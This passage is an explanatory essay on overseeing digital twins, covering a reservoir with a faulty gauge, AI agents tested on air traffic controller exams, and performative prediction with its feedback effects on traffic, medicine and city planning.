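Ben Daya, Audy and Ben Daya (2026), in *Beyond Compliance*, propose something similar for digital twins in ports, energy networks and cities. They reviewed 78 sources and concluded that current governance is mostly procedural. They want organisations to validate a twin's assumptions continually, look for harm to particular groups, and let those affected help revise its objectives. They have not yet tested the framework in a working organisation, and a committee, like an operator, can approve things without reading them. Institutional oversight can improve the operator's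 conditions, but a committee that meets monthly cannot stop a release of water tonight, so someone or something still has to act at the time.

An owner can also test the overseers. The hospital could insert known bad recommendations among the real ones and have the software block any that the manager approves. At a 95% confidence level, a manager who catches all 20 planted errors could still be missing up to about 14% of such errors. Showing a miss rate below 5% takes 59 catches in a row, or nearly 12 working weeks at one test per shift. The tests also have to resemble real errors, because a manager who reliably spots a child assigned to a geriatric ward may still miss a patient who needs oxygen but is assigned to a bed without an oxygen supply.

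Designers can also make the system stay safe when nobody responds. If the bed manager doesn't answer, the patient could stay where they are while the software alerts a second manager. An insulin pump could return to a steady dose that a doctor set beforehand, but the reservoir has no default as harmless as these.

Owners can test such a design with a drill in which the operator does nothing. If the result is acceptable, the operator is an extra layer of protection. If the tank overflows, the plant's safety depends on one person's attention, and Green's objection applies in full.

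## When the twin's choice is not what people expected

Operators usually step in because a twin has done something they didn't expect. A divergence is a difference between what the twin chooses or recommends and what operators or affected people expected. It doesn't show who is right, and whether a choice counts as a divergence depends on whose expectation is used. If a reservoir's gates open on a dry evening, the farmers downstream may be surprised, while the engineer on duty had seen the rain forecast and expected it.

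### Four causes

Divergences have four main causes, and each calls for a different response.

| Cause | Example at the reservoir | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| The twin's data or model are wrong | The gauge reads too high | A reading from another source |
| People have the facts wrong | The engineer hasn't seen the latest rain forecast | The data behind the choice |
| Both have the facts right, but the twin's goal differs from what people want | Farmers put a higher price on their fields | A decision about how much each cost should count |
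| The choice works but breaks a norm that others rely on | The gates open before the usual warning to people downstream | Asking the people who rely on the norm |

Wrong data can come from a faulty sensor, from tampering, or from drift, which is a growing mismatch between the twin and the real system as either one changes. A clogged gauge may produce an absurd reading, but an attacker can choose a false reading that leads to a believable decision, so the most dangerous tampering may not lead to a decision that surprises anyone.

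The model can also be wrong from the start. The developers of the London airspace twin learned of such errors from air traffic controllers. Karp and Iannotta report in the magazine *Aerospace America* that controllers sometimes looked at the simulated traffic and objected that an aircraft would not have come in there, or that a sector had the wrong shape.

In the same job, people can lack information that software has. A controller normally looks after one sector, a block of airspace, while software can calculate a flight's whole route. A controller quoted in Stuff's *Will AI help air traffic controllers keep planes flying safely* (2026) points out that even a small adjustment to speed or heading can make a big difference to the overall flight. Someone who sees only the adjustment might think it pointless.

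Before an aircraft passes from one sector to the next, the two controllers agree on its heading and height. In *Trustworthy AI*, an observational study of UK controllers, Procter and Rouncefield (2025) report that failing to hand over an aircraft as agreed counts as bad controlling. The aircraft might be safe at another height, but the next controller has probably planned around the agreed one.

### A gauge that reads 40 cm too high

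In the reservoir example, the model put the level at 10.0 m, the gauge read 10.4 m, and the twin opened the gates. Suppose the gauge was reading 0.4 m too high, so a correct reading would have been 10.0 m. The storm, the costs and the formulas stay the same.

| | Faulty reading, 10.4 m | Correct reading, 10.0 m |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated level now | 10.2 m | 10.0 m |
| Risk of overflow with gates shut | 9.1% | 2.3% |
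| Expected cost with gates shut | €912,000 | €228,000 |
| Expected cost with a release | €338,000 | €304,000 |
| Twin's choice | Release | Keep gates shut |

Although every step of the twin's calculation is correct, the fault alone reverses its decision, so it floods the farmland when keeping the gates shut would have been cheaper on average.

The 40 cm gap between the model and the gauge would not have revealed the fault. Each has a typical error of 0.2 m, so they will differ by 40 cm or more about 16% of the time by chance. The gap also shrinks if the fault persists. Suppose the water stays at 10.0 m, the gauge keeps reading 10.4 m and no new uncertainty enters the model. Each update then moves the model's estimate closer to the gauge reading. The gap is 40 cm at the first reading, 20 cm at the second and 13 cm at the third, so an engineer who looks at the screen later would see the model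 and the gauge nearly agree.

A gauge that reads 0.4 m too low is more dangerous. If the correct reading is 10.4 m but the gauge shows 10.0 m, the twin keeps the gates shut, which adds 574,000 euros to the expected cost. The unnecessary release adds only 76,000 euros, but it is the one people will notice, because the gates also stay shut on ordinary days.

### Two agents take the trainee controllers' exams

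Examiners failed two air traffic control agents on safety even though the aircraft in the exams never came too close to each other. No sensor could therefore settle the disagreement, whereas reading the true water level would settle the question at the reservoir.

Project Bluebird, which built the London airspace twin, ran the exams. It is a partnership between NATS, the UK's main air traffic control provider, the Alan Turing Institute and the University of Exeter. *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* (Carvell, Thomas and colleagues, 2026) describes how the project adapted the first course at NATS's training college, a five-month programme with about 30 practice exercises. Agents can run the practice exercises any number of times, but the exam exercises are hidden from them, as they are from human trainees.

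The Hawk agent follows a decision tree of rules, which its developers wrote from interviews with experts, talks with instructors and training materials. The Falcon agent instead represents each aircraft's route as a series of points and heights, and an optimisation algorithm adjusts them to find safe, efficient paths to the agreed exits.

Each agent controlled simulated traffic in a fictional sector called Medway in three 30-minute sessions. An instructor watched each session, graded Safety, Controlling, Planning and Coordination on a four-point scale, and wrote down the reasons. A certified assessor then used the three reports together to give each competency a final grade. The exams left out radio communication and "human factors", such as a trainee's attitude and resilience after mistakes. To pass, a candidate needs a satisfactory grade in every competency assessed.

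| Agent and date | Safety | Controlling | Planning | Coordination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon, January 2025 | Failed | Failed | Failed | Passed |
| Hawk, January 2025 | Failed | Failed | Failed | Failed |
| Hawk, August 2025 | Failed | Passed | Passed | Passed |

Falcon did well at Coordination because its developers required every plan to meet the agreed exit conditions. It did worse at Controlling, where it tended to look for highly optimised paths rather than the orderly, repeatable techniques that the college teaches. In January, Hawk failed three times to get aircraft to their agreed exit heights, and one failure affected two other sectors. Its developers then changed its rules so that it identified conflicts earlier and positioned aircraft in advance, and in August every aircraft left at the right height.

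In the course, aircraft must stay at least five nautical miles apart horizontally or 1,000 feet apart vertically. Falcon met this standard throughout its exams, but the examiners found "multiple scenarios where safety was not ensured". Hawk kept its aircraft apart too, but the examiners recorded one unsafe instruction and six failures to ensure separation.

### Why keeping aircraft apart was not enough

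Ensuring separation means giving instructions that will keep aircraft apart even if the controller says nothing more. Suppose an aircraft has to climb through the height at which another is crossing its path. The controller could clear the whole climb and plan to turn one of them two minutes later, but this relies on a second instruction, which a busy radio channel or a slow pilot could delay. The college's method is to stop the climb 1,000 feet below the other aircraft until the two have passed, so that a missed instruction causes a delay rather than a collision risk.

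Carvell and colleagues describe this as a fail-safe approach that must work in any weather and however slowly pilots respond. *Online Action-Stacking Improves Reinforcement Learning Performance for Air Traffic Control* (2026) includes the same requirement among the skills its scenarios train and test, but those scenarios contain only one or two aircraft.

The examiners had good reason to look beyond the outcome, because ninety minutes is a very short time to observe a rare event. If losses of separation occurred at random, an agent that averaged two an hour would still have about a 5% chance of getting through all three sessions without one. That rate would be intolerable in real airspace, so the clean record is only weak evidence that Falcon is safe. The examiners could learn much more by asking, for each instruction, what would have happened if the next one had come late.

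Anyone who saw only Falcon's final tracks might conclude that it chose well. The reservoir's release has the opposite problem, because it can look like a mistake to the farmers even when it was the better bet.

Examiners may still mark down an unfamiliar style that is safe. Carvell and colleagues checked whether the instructors at least agreed with each other. They replayed 19 half-hour sessions, some by trainees and some by agents, and at least seven instructors graded each one. The average correlation between two instructors' rankings was 0.59, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. This is moderate agreement, far above chance, and the instructors were about as consistent when grading agents as when grading trainees.

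Instructors from one college may share the same preferences, so their agreement doesn't prove that they were right. This is a concern to some extent for Falcon's Controlling grade, which partly reflects how closely its technique resembled the one the college teaches. It is much less of a concern for Safety, because anybody can describe the flaw in an instruction that works only if a later one arrives in time.

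NATS attributes part of the result to limited processing power. In *Exploring the potential of AI*, an interview for CANSO, the air traffic control industry's trade body, Richard Cannon of NATS says the developers had to limit how far ahead one agent planned so that it could keep up with the exam. The agent then sometimes struggled with long-term planning and failed, but Cannon considers its design sound. The agent was presumably Falcon, since Hawk doesn't plan beyond its next instruction. A faster computer might therefore improve Falcon's grades, but a lack of processing power wouldn't explain why Hawk still failed Safety after seven months of changes to its rules.

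Making Hawk more cautious across the board would probably not fix it either, because an agent can apparently be too cautious in one situation and not cautious enough in another. Procter, De Ath and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control*, had controllers watch both agents and comment aloud. The controllers thought Hawk was too cautious about one aircraft catching up with another at 12 knots, a speed at which closing a gap of five nautical miles takes 25 minutes. They were also baffled that Hawk kept steering another aircraft that could have resumed its own navigation.

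### The live trials planned for 2026

The exams used fictional traffic, and Project Bluebird planned to follow them with "shadow" trials on live traffic in 2026. As Karp and Iannotta describe the plan, an agent would receive the same real-time information as the controllers at Swanwick, the centre that manages most of the airspace over England and Wales. It would send its instructions only to simulated aircraft in the twin, so it could not affect a real flight. The researchers would then compare its performance with the controllers'.

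In preparatory trials with past flights, an agent controlled the airspace from 20,000 to 30,000 feet above London while human controllers managed the layer above. The Turing Institute called the results promising. In January 2026, Keane and colleagues still described the live trial as an aim. NATS's *Award winning AI research for the future of UK airspace* (2026), an update from March, reports two prizes for the project but no trial results. As of early December 2026, the partners do not appear to have published any.

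Even in a successful trial, nobody would observe how the agent's instructions would have affected real traffic, because the aircraft would follow the human controllers' instructions. Once the agent turns an aircraft that the controller left alone, the simulated traffic no longer matches the real traffic, and the rest of the comparison depends on how well the twin simulates flights. The trial could show how often the agent and the controllers differ, but somebody would still have to work out why they differed each time, and a count of near misses would not be enough to explain it.

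### How much a surprise tells an operator

When faults are rare, most strange recommendations can come from a twin that is working properly, though an operator who sees one may well suspect a fault. Suppose faults affect the reservoir's twin in 1% of hours, and the engineer finds its advice surprising in 40% of faulty hours and 2% of sound ones. Over 10,000 hours, there would be 40 surprises in the 100 faulty hours and 198 in the 9,900 sound hours. Only 40 of the 238 surprises, or about 17%, would occur during a fault.

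A surprise is therefore a good reason to check, since a fault is then 17 times as likely as usual. But an engineer who treats every surprise as a fault will be wrong about five times out of six. The other 60 faulty hours produce no surprise, so an engineer who checks only when the advice looks odd will miss most of the faults.

The share of surprises that signal a fault depends heavily on how common faults are. If a storm clogs gauges so often that 10% of hours are faulty, the share is 69%. It also depends on how well the engineer knows the twin. With faults back at 1% of hours, the share is 45% for an engineer who knows the twin well enough to be surprised in only 0.5% of sound hours.

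Air traffic controllers seem to learn in this way where their tools are unreliable. One told Procter and Rouncefield that at least half of the potential conflicts one tool showed were never conflicts, and that the skill lay in weeding them out. Another thought a tool was "spot on" 90% of the time and had learned where to be careful with the rest. The study included discussions with 12 controllers, and these figures are recollections, not measurements. They still show why an experienced operator's surprise deserves more weight than a newcomer's.

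An engineer with no time to check should usually let the release go ahead. The release wastes 76,000 euros on average if the gauge reads 0.4 m too high, whereas blocking it costs 574,000 euros if the gauge is right. Blocking is therefore cheaper on average only if the engineer is at least 88% sure that the gauge has this fault. When the only evidence is that the twin's choice was unexpected, the probability of the fault is 17%. The balance would be different for a drug dose that could kill if wrong but would do little harm if given an hour late.

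### What to check, and in what order

It makes sense to start with the checks that could make the others unnecessary. There is little point in arguing about the price of farmland if the water is 40 cm lower than the screen shows. For the reservoir, a sensible order would be:

1. Work out how long the decision can wait and whether anyone could reverse it. Delay the action if that is safe.
2. Compare the most important reading with a source that the twin doesn't use, such as a painted scale on the dam wall. Make sure the data are recent.
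3. Look for changes, such as maintenance work, a new model version, a landslide or an unexplained login. Several predictions that missed in the same direction may point to drift.
4. Find out what information the twin used that the operator didn't have.
5. If the facts hold up, see which cost or limit decided the choice, and take any dispute about it to the owner.
6. Ask who relies on the usual way of doing things, and warn them before the action if possible.

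Even an imperfect independent reading helps a lot. Suppose a second gauge disagrees with the first in 80% of faulty hours and 5% of sound ones, whether or not the advice was surprising. After surprising advice, disagreement raises the chance of a fault from 17% to 76%, and agreement lowers it to 4%. Since 76% is below the 88% needed to block the release, the engineer should send someone to read the scale on the wall if time allows.

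Controllers already do much of this. Procter and Rouncefield (2026), in *Trust & Air Traffic Control*, found through observations in two UK operations rooms and interviews that controllers learn from experience and from colleagues which unusual cases need checking, and compare one tool with another when in doubt. They are also trained never to rely solely on tools. They need practice to keep this up, and UK controllers must spend at least 14 hours a month controlling traffic to stay qualified.

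### What explanations can show

The fourth and fifth checks are much easier if the twin can explain its choice. A useful explanation shows the operator which inputs mattered, what the alternatives were and what would have changed the result. For the reservoir, the software could calculate that the twin would have kept the gates shut if the gauge had read less than about 10.08 m. The engineer then knows what to look for on the dam wall. Without that figure, the engineer might spend the available time checking the rain forecast.

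The explanation people need depends on their role. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agent for Air Traffic Control*, a case study of an imagined future trial, points out that a controller needs a quick reason in the language of the job, such as why this aircraft should turn now. A developer investigating a fault needs the software's internal values, and a regulator needs evidence that connects its behaviour to established standards. Longer explanations can also distract a controller from the traffic.

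The case study also considers showing controllers the agent's estimate of how well things are likely to go. A sudden drop might be a useful warning. But the estimate predicts the reward from training, not safety, so researchers would have to test how the two are related before anyone relied on the estimate.

There is not much evidence yet that explanations improve operators' judgement. Procter, De Ath and colleagues tested two kinds of explanation with Hawk and Falcon. The display marked the other aircraft an agent was taking into account, and for Falcon it also drew the planned paths. The markings helped the controllers see that Hawk was being too cautious because it had counted the slow catch-up as a threat. Falcon's display contained more information, but the controllers found it harder to interpret.

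The findings are preliminary, and the paper doesn't give the number of controllers. It reports what they said about the displays but doesn't report whether they became better at accepting good instructions and rejecting bad ones. The physicians in Festor's study didn't look at explanations any more when the advice was unsafe than when it was safe.

The agents' actions mattered more to the controllers than how well the display explained them. One controller described growing more negative each time an agent failed to plan early for a pair of aircraft. This is a reasonable way to learn, but a controller who becomes negative enough may start to reject good instructions too.

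### When a plausible explanation misleads

An explanation can describe the twin's calculation accurately and still mislead if the calculation began with bad data. With the faulty gauge, the twin's explanation would be that the level is 10.2 m, the rain will add 0.6 m, the risk of overflow is 9.1% and a release costs less. The explanation would be the same if the gauge were sound and read 10.4 m.

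Such an explanation provides almost no evidence about the gauge, even when it is convincing. Suppose the engineer finds the twin's explanation convincing in 90% of surprising cases where the system is sound and 85% of those where it is faulty. A convincing explanation then lowers the chance of a fault only from 17% to 16%, whereas agreement from the second gauge lowered it to 4%. An engineer with time for only one check should look at the second gauge.

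The screen can at least show where the numbers came from. In the imagined air traffic trial, a radar gap or an out-of-date flight plan could make the agent's advice unreliable without any obvious sign to the controller. If the explanation included the age of each input and any disagreement between sensors, the controller could see some of these failures. It wouldn't reveal that a recent reading came from an inaccurate gauge.

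Wrong goals are even harder to find this way. According to the same case study, an agent trained with the wrong priorities will be consistently wrong in ways that explanations alone may not reveal. The reservoir controller that puts no value on stored water could accurately explain each daily release. The engineer could check the gauge, the forecast and the arithmetic every morning and find no errors, and the farmers would still have no water in August.

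## How a twin's goals and forecasts change the system it models

The farmers who have no water in August could agree that the twin's calculations are correct and still object to its objective function, which gives stored water no value. Whoever chose that function decided who would get the water, and did so before any storm arrived. A twin's forecasts can also change the real system, because people act on the forecasts they see.

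### The price of a flooded field

In the reservoir example, the twin weighs 10 million euros of damage in the town against 300,000 euros of damage to farmland, so it treats one overflow as being as bad as about 33 floods on the fields. It therefore opens the gates whenever a release lowers the risk of overflow by more than 3 percentage points. In the example's storm, a release lowers the risk by about 8.7 points, so it would break even if the damage to farmland were about 874,000 euros.

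A break-even figure helps in a dispute because people only have to agree on whether the price is above or below it. Suppose the dam's owner worked out the 300,000 euros from crop prices, and the farmers say that soil damage brings their loss to 500,000. The twin would release the water in this storm at either price. In milder storms, where a release lowers the risk by between 3 and 5 points, it would flood the fields at the owner's price but keep the gates shut at the farmers' price.

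A soil survey could settle part of this, but not whether a euro lost by a farmer with no savings should count the same as a euro lost by an insured shop in the town. The formula gives both losses equal weight. On average, the release saves the town 874,000 euros and costs the farmers 300,000. The town could compensate the farmers in full and still be better off, but the twin's total is the same whether or not anyone compensates them.

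The price might come from the owner, a consultant or a default setting that the supplier never changed. The farmers can contest it only if they know that it exists and who can change it. Korenhof, Blok and Kloppenburg (2021), in *Steering Representations*, explain why such choices are easy to miss. Optimising a field of corn requires an idea of good corn, which might mean more of it, a better taste or a deeper yellow. Once designers build that idea into the software, people can mistake it for a fact about the corn.

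### What the twin measures

A harm that nobody measures has no weight in a twin's decisions. Burr and colleagues describe a city twin that models floods but not heat. It can show planners which streets a new drain would protect, but not which flats will become dangerously hot in July. Investment, building permits and insurance then follow the flood forecasts, and the more the city builds around them, the harder it becomes to change priorities. The example is an illustration, not a study of a particular city, but the mechanism is plausible.

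The choice often depends on what is easy to measure. Korenhof and colleagues point out that on a pig farm, it is easier to record how much the animals eat and grow than how comfortable they are. A twin built on those records can make meat production more efficient but can do little for the pigs, though better sensors might help. The problem in their forest example is harder to fix because much of the life in soil is unknown. A twin that manages a forest for the species on its list could harm others that nobody has recorded.

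*Stakeholder Perspectives on Digital Twin Implementation Challenges in Healthcare* (Xames and Topcu, 2025) examines a twin of staff workload at a family medicine clinic with more than 50 physicians. The twin's long-term aim was to reduce burnout. Xames and Topcu interviewed two people from each of four groups: family doctors, engineers, organisational psychologists and implementation scientists, who study how new methods come into use. The eight interviewees named 66 challenges. Only the engineers mentioned tracking performance indicators. The doctors and psychologists said that the benefits were hard to quantify and that there was pressure for immediate results. The doctors also feared that the twin would add to their work.

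With two people per group, a gap in one group's list means little, and the study didn't test any indicators. Still, the doctors' worries suggest how a poor indicator could do damage. If the twin measured workload as hours of appointments, it could reduce the figure by shortening appointments, even though the doctors would get more tired from writing up their notes at home in the evening.

A twin's decisions can also stop it from collecting evidence against them. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) describes a "sampling feedback loop", in which decisions based on a model reduce the data it later receives about some groups, sometimes until those groups disappear from the data entirely. For instance, a transport twin that cuts a quiet bus route stops getting data about the people who needed the bus.

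### From describing to steering

Engineers correct a digital twin when it doesn't match the building it models. But when the twin contains a target, the building has to change to match the twin. If the target is 21 degrees and the building is at 19, the boiler has to supply more heat. Korenhof and colleagues call this "norm reversal". They argue that a twin is best understood as a technique for steering a real system towards a goal through representations, hence the phrase "steering representations" in their title.

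A twin's steering affects people's attention as well as the machinery. Korenhof and colleagues imagine a dairy farmer who manages the milk through a twin and visits the cows only occasionally, to check that they match the data. They also warn that people can stop considering options the twin doesn't represent, although they accept that software may find options nobody had thought of. Their argument is philosophical, and they did not measure how often either happens. There is, however, a mathematical theory of the effect of forecasts.

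### Forecasts that change the outcome

A performative prediction changes the outcome it predicts because people or machines act on it. It can be self-fulfilling, as when a bank expects a borrower to default and charges more interest, which makes default more likely. It can also be self-defeating, as when drivers hear that a road is clear and fill it.

The survey *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) reports that the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that reliable economic forecasts were impossible because forecasts affect the outcomes they predict. In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, replied that a public forecast can still come true if the outcome lies within a fixed range and changes continuously with the forecast.

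Suppose a city's traffic twin publishes a forecast each morning of the queue at a bridge. If it forecast no queue, 100 cars would turn up. For every ten cars in the forecast, six drivers go another way:

actual queue = 100 − 0.6 × forecast queue

Each evening, the twin corrects itself by taking that day's queue as the next day's forecast. The table also shows a city where drivers respond twice as strongly, so 1.2 replaces 0.6. A queue can't fall below zero.

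| Day | Forecast, with 0.6 | Actual queue | Forecast, with 1.2 | Actual queue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 40 | 100 | 0 |
| 2 | 40 | 76 | 0 | 100 |
| 3 | 76 | 54.4 | 100 | 0 |
| 4 | 54.4 | 67.4 | 0 | 100 |
| 5 | 67.4 | 59.6 | 100 | 0 |

With 0.6, the forecast settles at 62.5 cars, because 100 − 0.6 × 62.5 is 62.5. Each correction leaves the forecast six tenths as far from 62.5 as it was before, and after eight corrections it is less than one car away. With 1.2, each correction overshoots by more than the last, so the queue ends up swinging between 0 and 100 even if the first forecast is a sensible 50.

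An accurate forecast exists in the second city too, at about 45.5 cars. The twin could reach it by moving its forecast only halfway towards each day's result, which would give forecasts of 100, 50, 45 and 45.5. So the swings come partly from the drivers and partly from how the twin updates its forecast.

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, developed the general theory. They write θ for a model's settings and D(θ) for the distribution of the data that appear once people use the model with those settings. The loss ℓ(z; θ) scores how badly the model does on a piece of data z. The performative risk is the average loss on the data that the model itself brings about:

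PR(θ) = E[ℓ(z; θ)], with z drawn from D(θ)

A model with settings θₛ is performatively stable if no other settings would do better on the data it has produced:

θₛ = the θ that minimises E[ℓ(z; θ)], with z drawn from D(θₛ)

In the bridge example, θ is the forecast, z is the queue and the loss is the squared error. The forecast of 62.5 is stable because retraining on the data it produces gives the same forecast. Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining settles at a stable point if ε < γ/β, where ε measures how strongly the data respond to the model, γ how sharply the loss rises away from the best settings, and β how strongly the slope of the loss depends on the data. In the example, γ and β are equal, so the limit on ε is 1, which lies between 0.6 and 1.2.

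### Why a stable forecast may not be the best policy

Perdomo and colleagues distinguish stability from performative optimality. The optimal model has the lowest PR(θ) when each model is evaluated on the data it would itself produce. A model is stable if no other model performs better on the data that the stable model produces. Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021), in *Outside the Echo Chamber*, note that stable models can be far from optimal.

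At the bridge, a forecast of 62.5 is both stable and the best available, since it has no error. It may still be bad for traffic. Suppose the 37.5 cars that go another way all use one side road, and the total delay on each route grows with the square of the number of cars. An even split would then minimise total delay, and the accurate forecast would cause about 6% more. To get an even split through the forecast alone, the twin would have to announce a queue of 83 when its model predicts 50.

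If the side road passes a school, the city might count delay and danger there three times as heavily. The best split would then be 75 cars on the bridge and 25 by the school, and to produce that split the twin would have to announce 42. Either false forecast would probably stop working once drivers noticed. The city would do better to publish the accurate figure and move traffic with signals or a toll, but it would still have to decide how heavily to count delay and danger on the school street.

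Accuracy can be a poor goal. Perdomo and colleagues give the example of a coin whose bias depends partly on the forecast. Suppose it lands heads 70% of the time when the forecast is 50%, and each further point in the forecast adds 0.2 points to the chance of heads. A forecast of 75% is stable because the coin then lands heads 75% of the time. With a forecast of 83%, the coin lands heads only 77% of the time, but the average squared error is lower because a more biased coin is easier to predict. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call reducing error by changing the outcome "steering", as opposed to "learning". If forecasts influenced a person in this way, an objective function that rewarded only accuracy would favour making that person more predictable.

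A medical forecast can stay accurate even when acting on it makes patients die sooner. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) describes a hypothetical cancer centre that starts giving radiotherapy only to the patients its model expects to live longest. The model predicts early death for patients with fast-growing tumours, so they no longer get radiotherapy. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy than slow-growing ones, so these patients die sooner than they would have with treatment. The survival gap between patients with fast-growing and slow-growing tumours widens, and the model looks as good as before or better.

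*Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating* (Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues, 2022) gives a less obvious example. A patient has a 50% risk of illness without treatment and a 10% risk with it. A risk score could settle at 30% and prompt a milder treatment that makes the risk 30%. No later data would contradict the score, though full treatment could have reduced the risk to 10%.

In *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, Perdomo (2025) proves that a forecaster can always find forecasts that match the outcomes they influence, even if those outcomes jump suddenly in response. He also proves that such forecasts may explain none of the variation in outcomes. For example, a school could predict a 50% chance of passing for every pupil and make that true by treating them all accordingly.

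The traffic model of Burr and colleagues doesn't distinguish stability from optimality. In this toy model, θ sets how much the app reroutes drivers, from 0 (never) to 1 (aggressively). More rerouting shortens the average journey but makes journey times less predictable. A social cost combines average journey time and unpredictability, and is lowest when θ is near 0.3. Burr and colleagues call this optimum the "performatively stable" point.

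But they compare each setting on the traffic it creates, so the minimum is the performative optimum. To test whether 0.3 is stable, they would have to hold the traffic at its pattern for 0.3 and check whether another setting would score better. Their cost function depends only on journey times, so with the traffic held fixed, every setting would score the same and count as stable.

The mix-up matters because Burr and colleagues use the example to explain lock-in. A city at 0.3 has the best option available by its own measure of cost, so it isn't locked into a poor choice. It could still be locked into a poor measure, such as one that ignores pedestrians. Burr and colleagues make that point too, and it doesn't depend on stability.

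### How lock-in happens

When a twin's forecasts influence decisions, more than one forecast can turn out to be correct. Suppose a city twin recommends a cycle lane on any road where it forecasts more than 300 cyclists a day. One road has 50 cyclists a day without a lane and would have 800 with one. If the twin forecasts 50, the city doesn't build the lane and 50 cyclists use the road. If it forecasts 800, the city builds the lane and 800 use the road. A twin that started by forecasting 50 could be right every day for 20 years, and the lane would never be built.

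Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable points to echo chambers. Engineers can easily check for stability by retraining the model on current data and seeing whether it changes. Finding out whether a better model exists is much harder, because current data generally don't show how people would respond to a model that nobody has tried.

Physical and social changes can then make the first choice harder to undo. Burr and colleagues list smart signals built around a twin's categories, roads and parking laid out to suit its targets, and residents who learn to think about travel in its terms. They see early signs in Singapore's road pricing, which adjusts tolls to shape traffic. Adjustable tolls show that the city is steering traffic, as intended, but they aren't evidence that it can no longer change its approach. The case for lock-in so far rests on theory and plausible examples, and Burr and colleagues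 themselves call for long-term studies of it.

### When several twins react alike

A twin that works well alone can cause problems when another twin operates alongside it. Suppose a second firm offers a traffic twin for the bridge, with the same formula and the same number of users, all drivers who previously ignored forecasts. Each twin diverts 6 cars for every 10 in the forecast, so together they divert 12. This raises the response from 0.6 to 1.2, and a queue that used to settle now swings between 0 and 100. Each firm could have tested its own twin alone and found no problem.

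Competition doesn't always have this effect. If the second firm took half of the first one's users, each twin would divert three cars for every ten and the total would stay at six. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner treat competition as a limit on how far any one service can steer people. That is true of each firm, but the queue depends on how many cars all the firms divert in total.

Electric cars that all charge at the cheapest hour create a peak in the same way and strain the grid, an example Burr and colleagues take from a 2019 simulation. Suppose 1,000 cars each need two hours at 7 kilowatts. If they all start when the price drops, they draw 7,000 kilowatts. If their charging were spread evenly over a six-hour night, they would draw about 2,300. Giving each car a random starting time would remove most of the peak without any communication between the cars, although some owners would pay slightly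 more.

Twins with different rules can also clash. Burr and colleagues imagine one manufacturer's cars changing lanes to avoid congestion. Another manufacturer's twin classifies the movement as an obstruction, the city's buses slow down as a precaution, and a traffic jam forms even though there was no obstruction. Testing each twin separately wouldn't reveal this, so somebody has to test them together.

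### Is this different from ordinary planning?

All planning changes the thing being planned. A council that expects a suburb to grow builds a road to it, and the road helps the suburb grow. *Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice* (2026) cites a study by the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Yuval Millo, which similarly found that a model for pricing financial options "made itself true" because traders used it. The paper treats such effects as a basic condition of all applied machine learning and recommends that institutions stay involved instead of looking for an equilibrium.

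The objection is right that influence alone is no reason to reject a twin, since a flood forecast that changed nothing would be useless. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* makes a related point about medicine, where a model that is well calibrated both before and after doctors start using it can't have changed any outcomes.

A twin differs from a conventional plan in its feedback loop, which *Digital Twins Need Feedback* (2026) also treats as the difference between a twin and a dashboard. A council might revise its plan every ten years, after a public argument about the last one, whereas a traffic twin can revise its forecast every day, without any need for argument, from data that its earlier forecasts helped to produce. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner add that older economic theory dealt with one central forecast for a whole economy, while a modern model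 makes a separate prediction for each person and can influence people individually.

These are differences of degree. A twin that a council consults once a year, before a public vote, is close to an ordinary plan and needs little more protection than one.

### Trials, comparison areas and a say for affected people

A trial period with a fixed end is the simplest safeguard, especially if the twin stops unless people vote to keep it. The interviews at the family medicine clinic suggest some demand for this, since the doctors mentioned being able to try the twin freely and the psychologists mentioned whether operational decisions could be reversed. A one-day trial at the bridge would be too short, because the forecast would be wrong by 60 cars, an error that a week or two of corrections would nearly remove. A trial of several years could reveal slower effects, but by then the city may have signed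 contracts and rebuilt junctions around the twin.

The city can also learn more from a trial by varying the forecast and recording what it published. If the twin always gives the same forecast on a wet Monday, nobody can separate the effect of the forecast from the effect of the rain. If the city randomly published a forecast of 60 cars on some days and 70 on others, the average queues would be 64 and 58 cars, showing that each extra car forecast shortens the queue by 0.6 cars on average. If queues typically vary by ten cars from day to day, the city would need about 44 days of each forecast to have a good chance of detecting the difference. It should tell drivers about the trial, since neither forecast is exactly right.

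None of this shows what would happen without a twin, and *Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems* (2024) points out that the framework of Perdomo and colleagues leaves that case out. A comparison group that the twin doesn't affect would show it. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues argue for such a group using the example of a risk score for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy that aspirin can help to prevent. Women with high scores get aspirin, so fewer of them fall ill, and a new model trained on their records would underestimate the danger of their warning signs. The remedy is to give a random group of women the usual care without the score and train the next model on their records.

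Those women are worse off because their doctors have less information. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues reply that without such a group, everyone's score would be less accurate. Under their assumptions, the total loss grows with the population to the power of two thirds, so a population 1,000 times larger has only 100 times the loss. This makes the case for such a group strong when a whole health service uses the risk score, and weaker when a single clinic does.

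The comparison is weaker still for a city, because the twin may divert drivers into the comparison district and so affect traffic there too. The city could instead switch the forecasts off in alternate weeks, although drivers' habits may carry over from one week to the next. A reservoir has no second valley to compare it with, and no owner should switch off flood protection in a storm as a test.

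Even a perfect comparison shows only what the twin changes, and the people affected may disagree about whether the change is good. Korenhof and colleagues suggest using twins to let a wide group of people explore different futures and look for a balance between their interests. In *Digital Twins of Socio-Technical Ecosystems to Drive Societal Change*, Bonetti, Bucchiarone and colleagues (2024) go further and want citizens to help design, produce and deliver services with the help of a twin, for instance to reduce food waste in an Italian city. The twin would use points, money and game-like challenges to encourage people to take part.

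The paper sets out a vision but doesn't evaluate it in use. The same twin would collect people's preferences and reward them for following its recommendations, and these two functions can conflict. Bonetti and colleagues would keep the rewards separate from the display of results, so that people can see what their efforts achieved. Letting people reject the goal before anyone attaches rewards to it would matter more.

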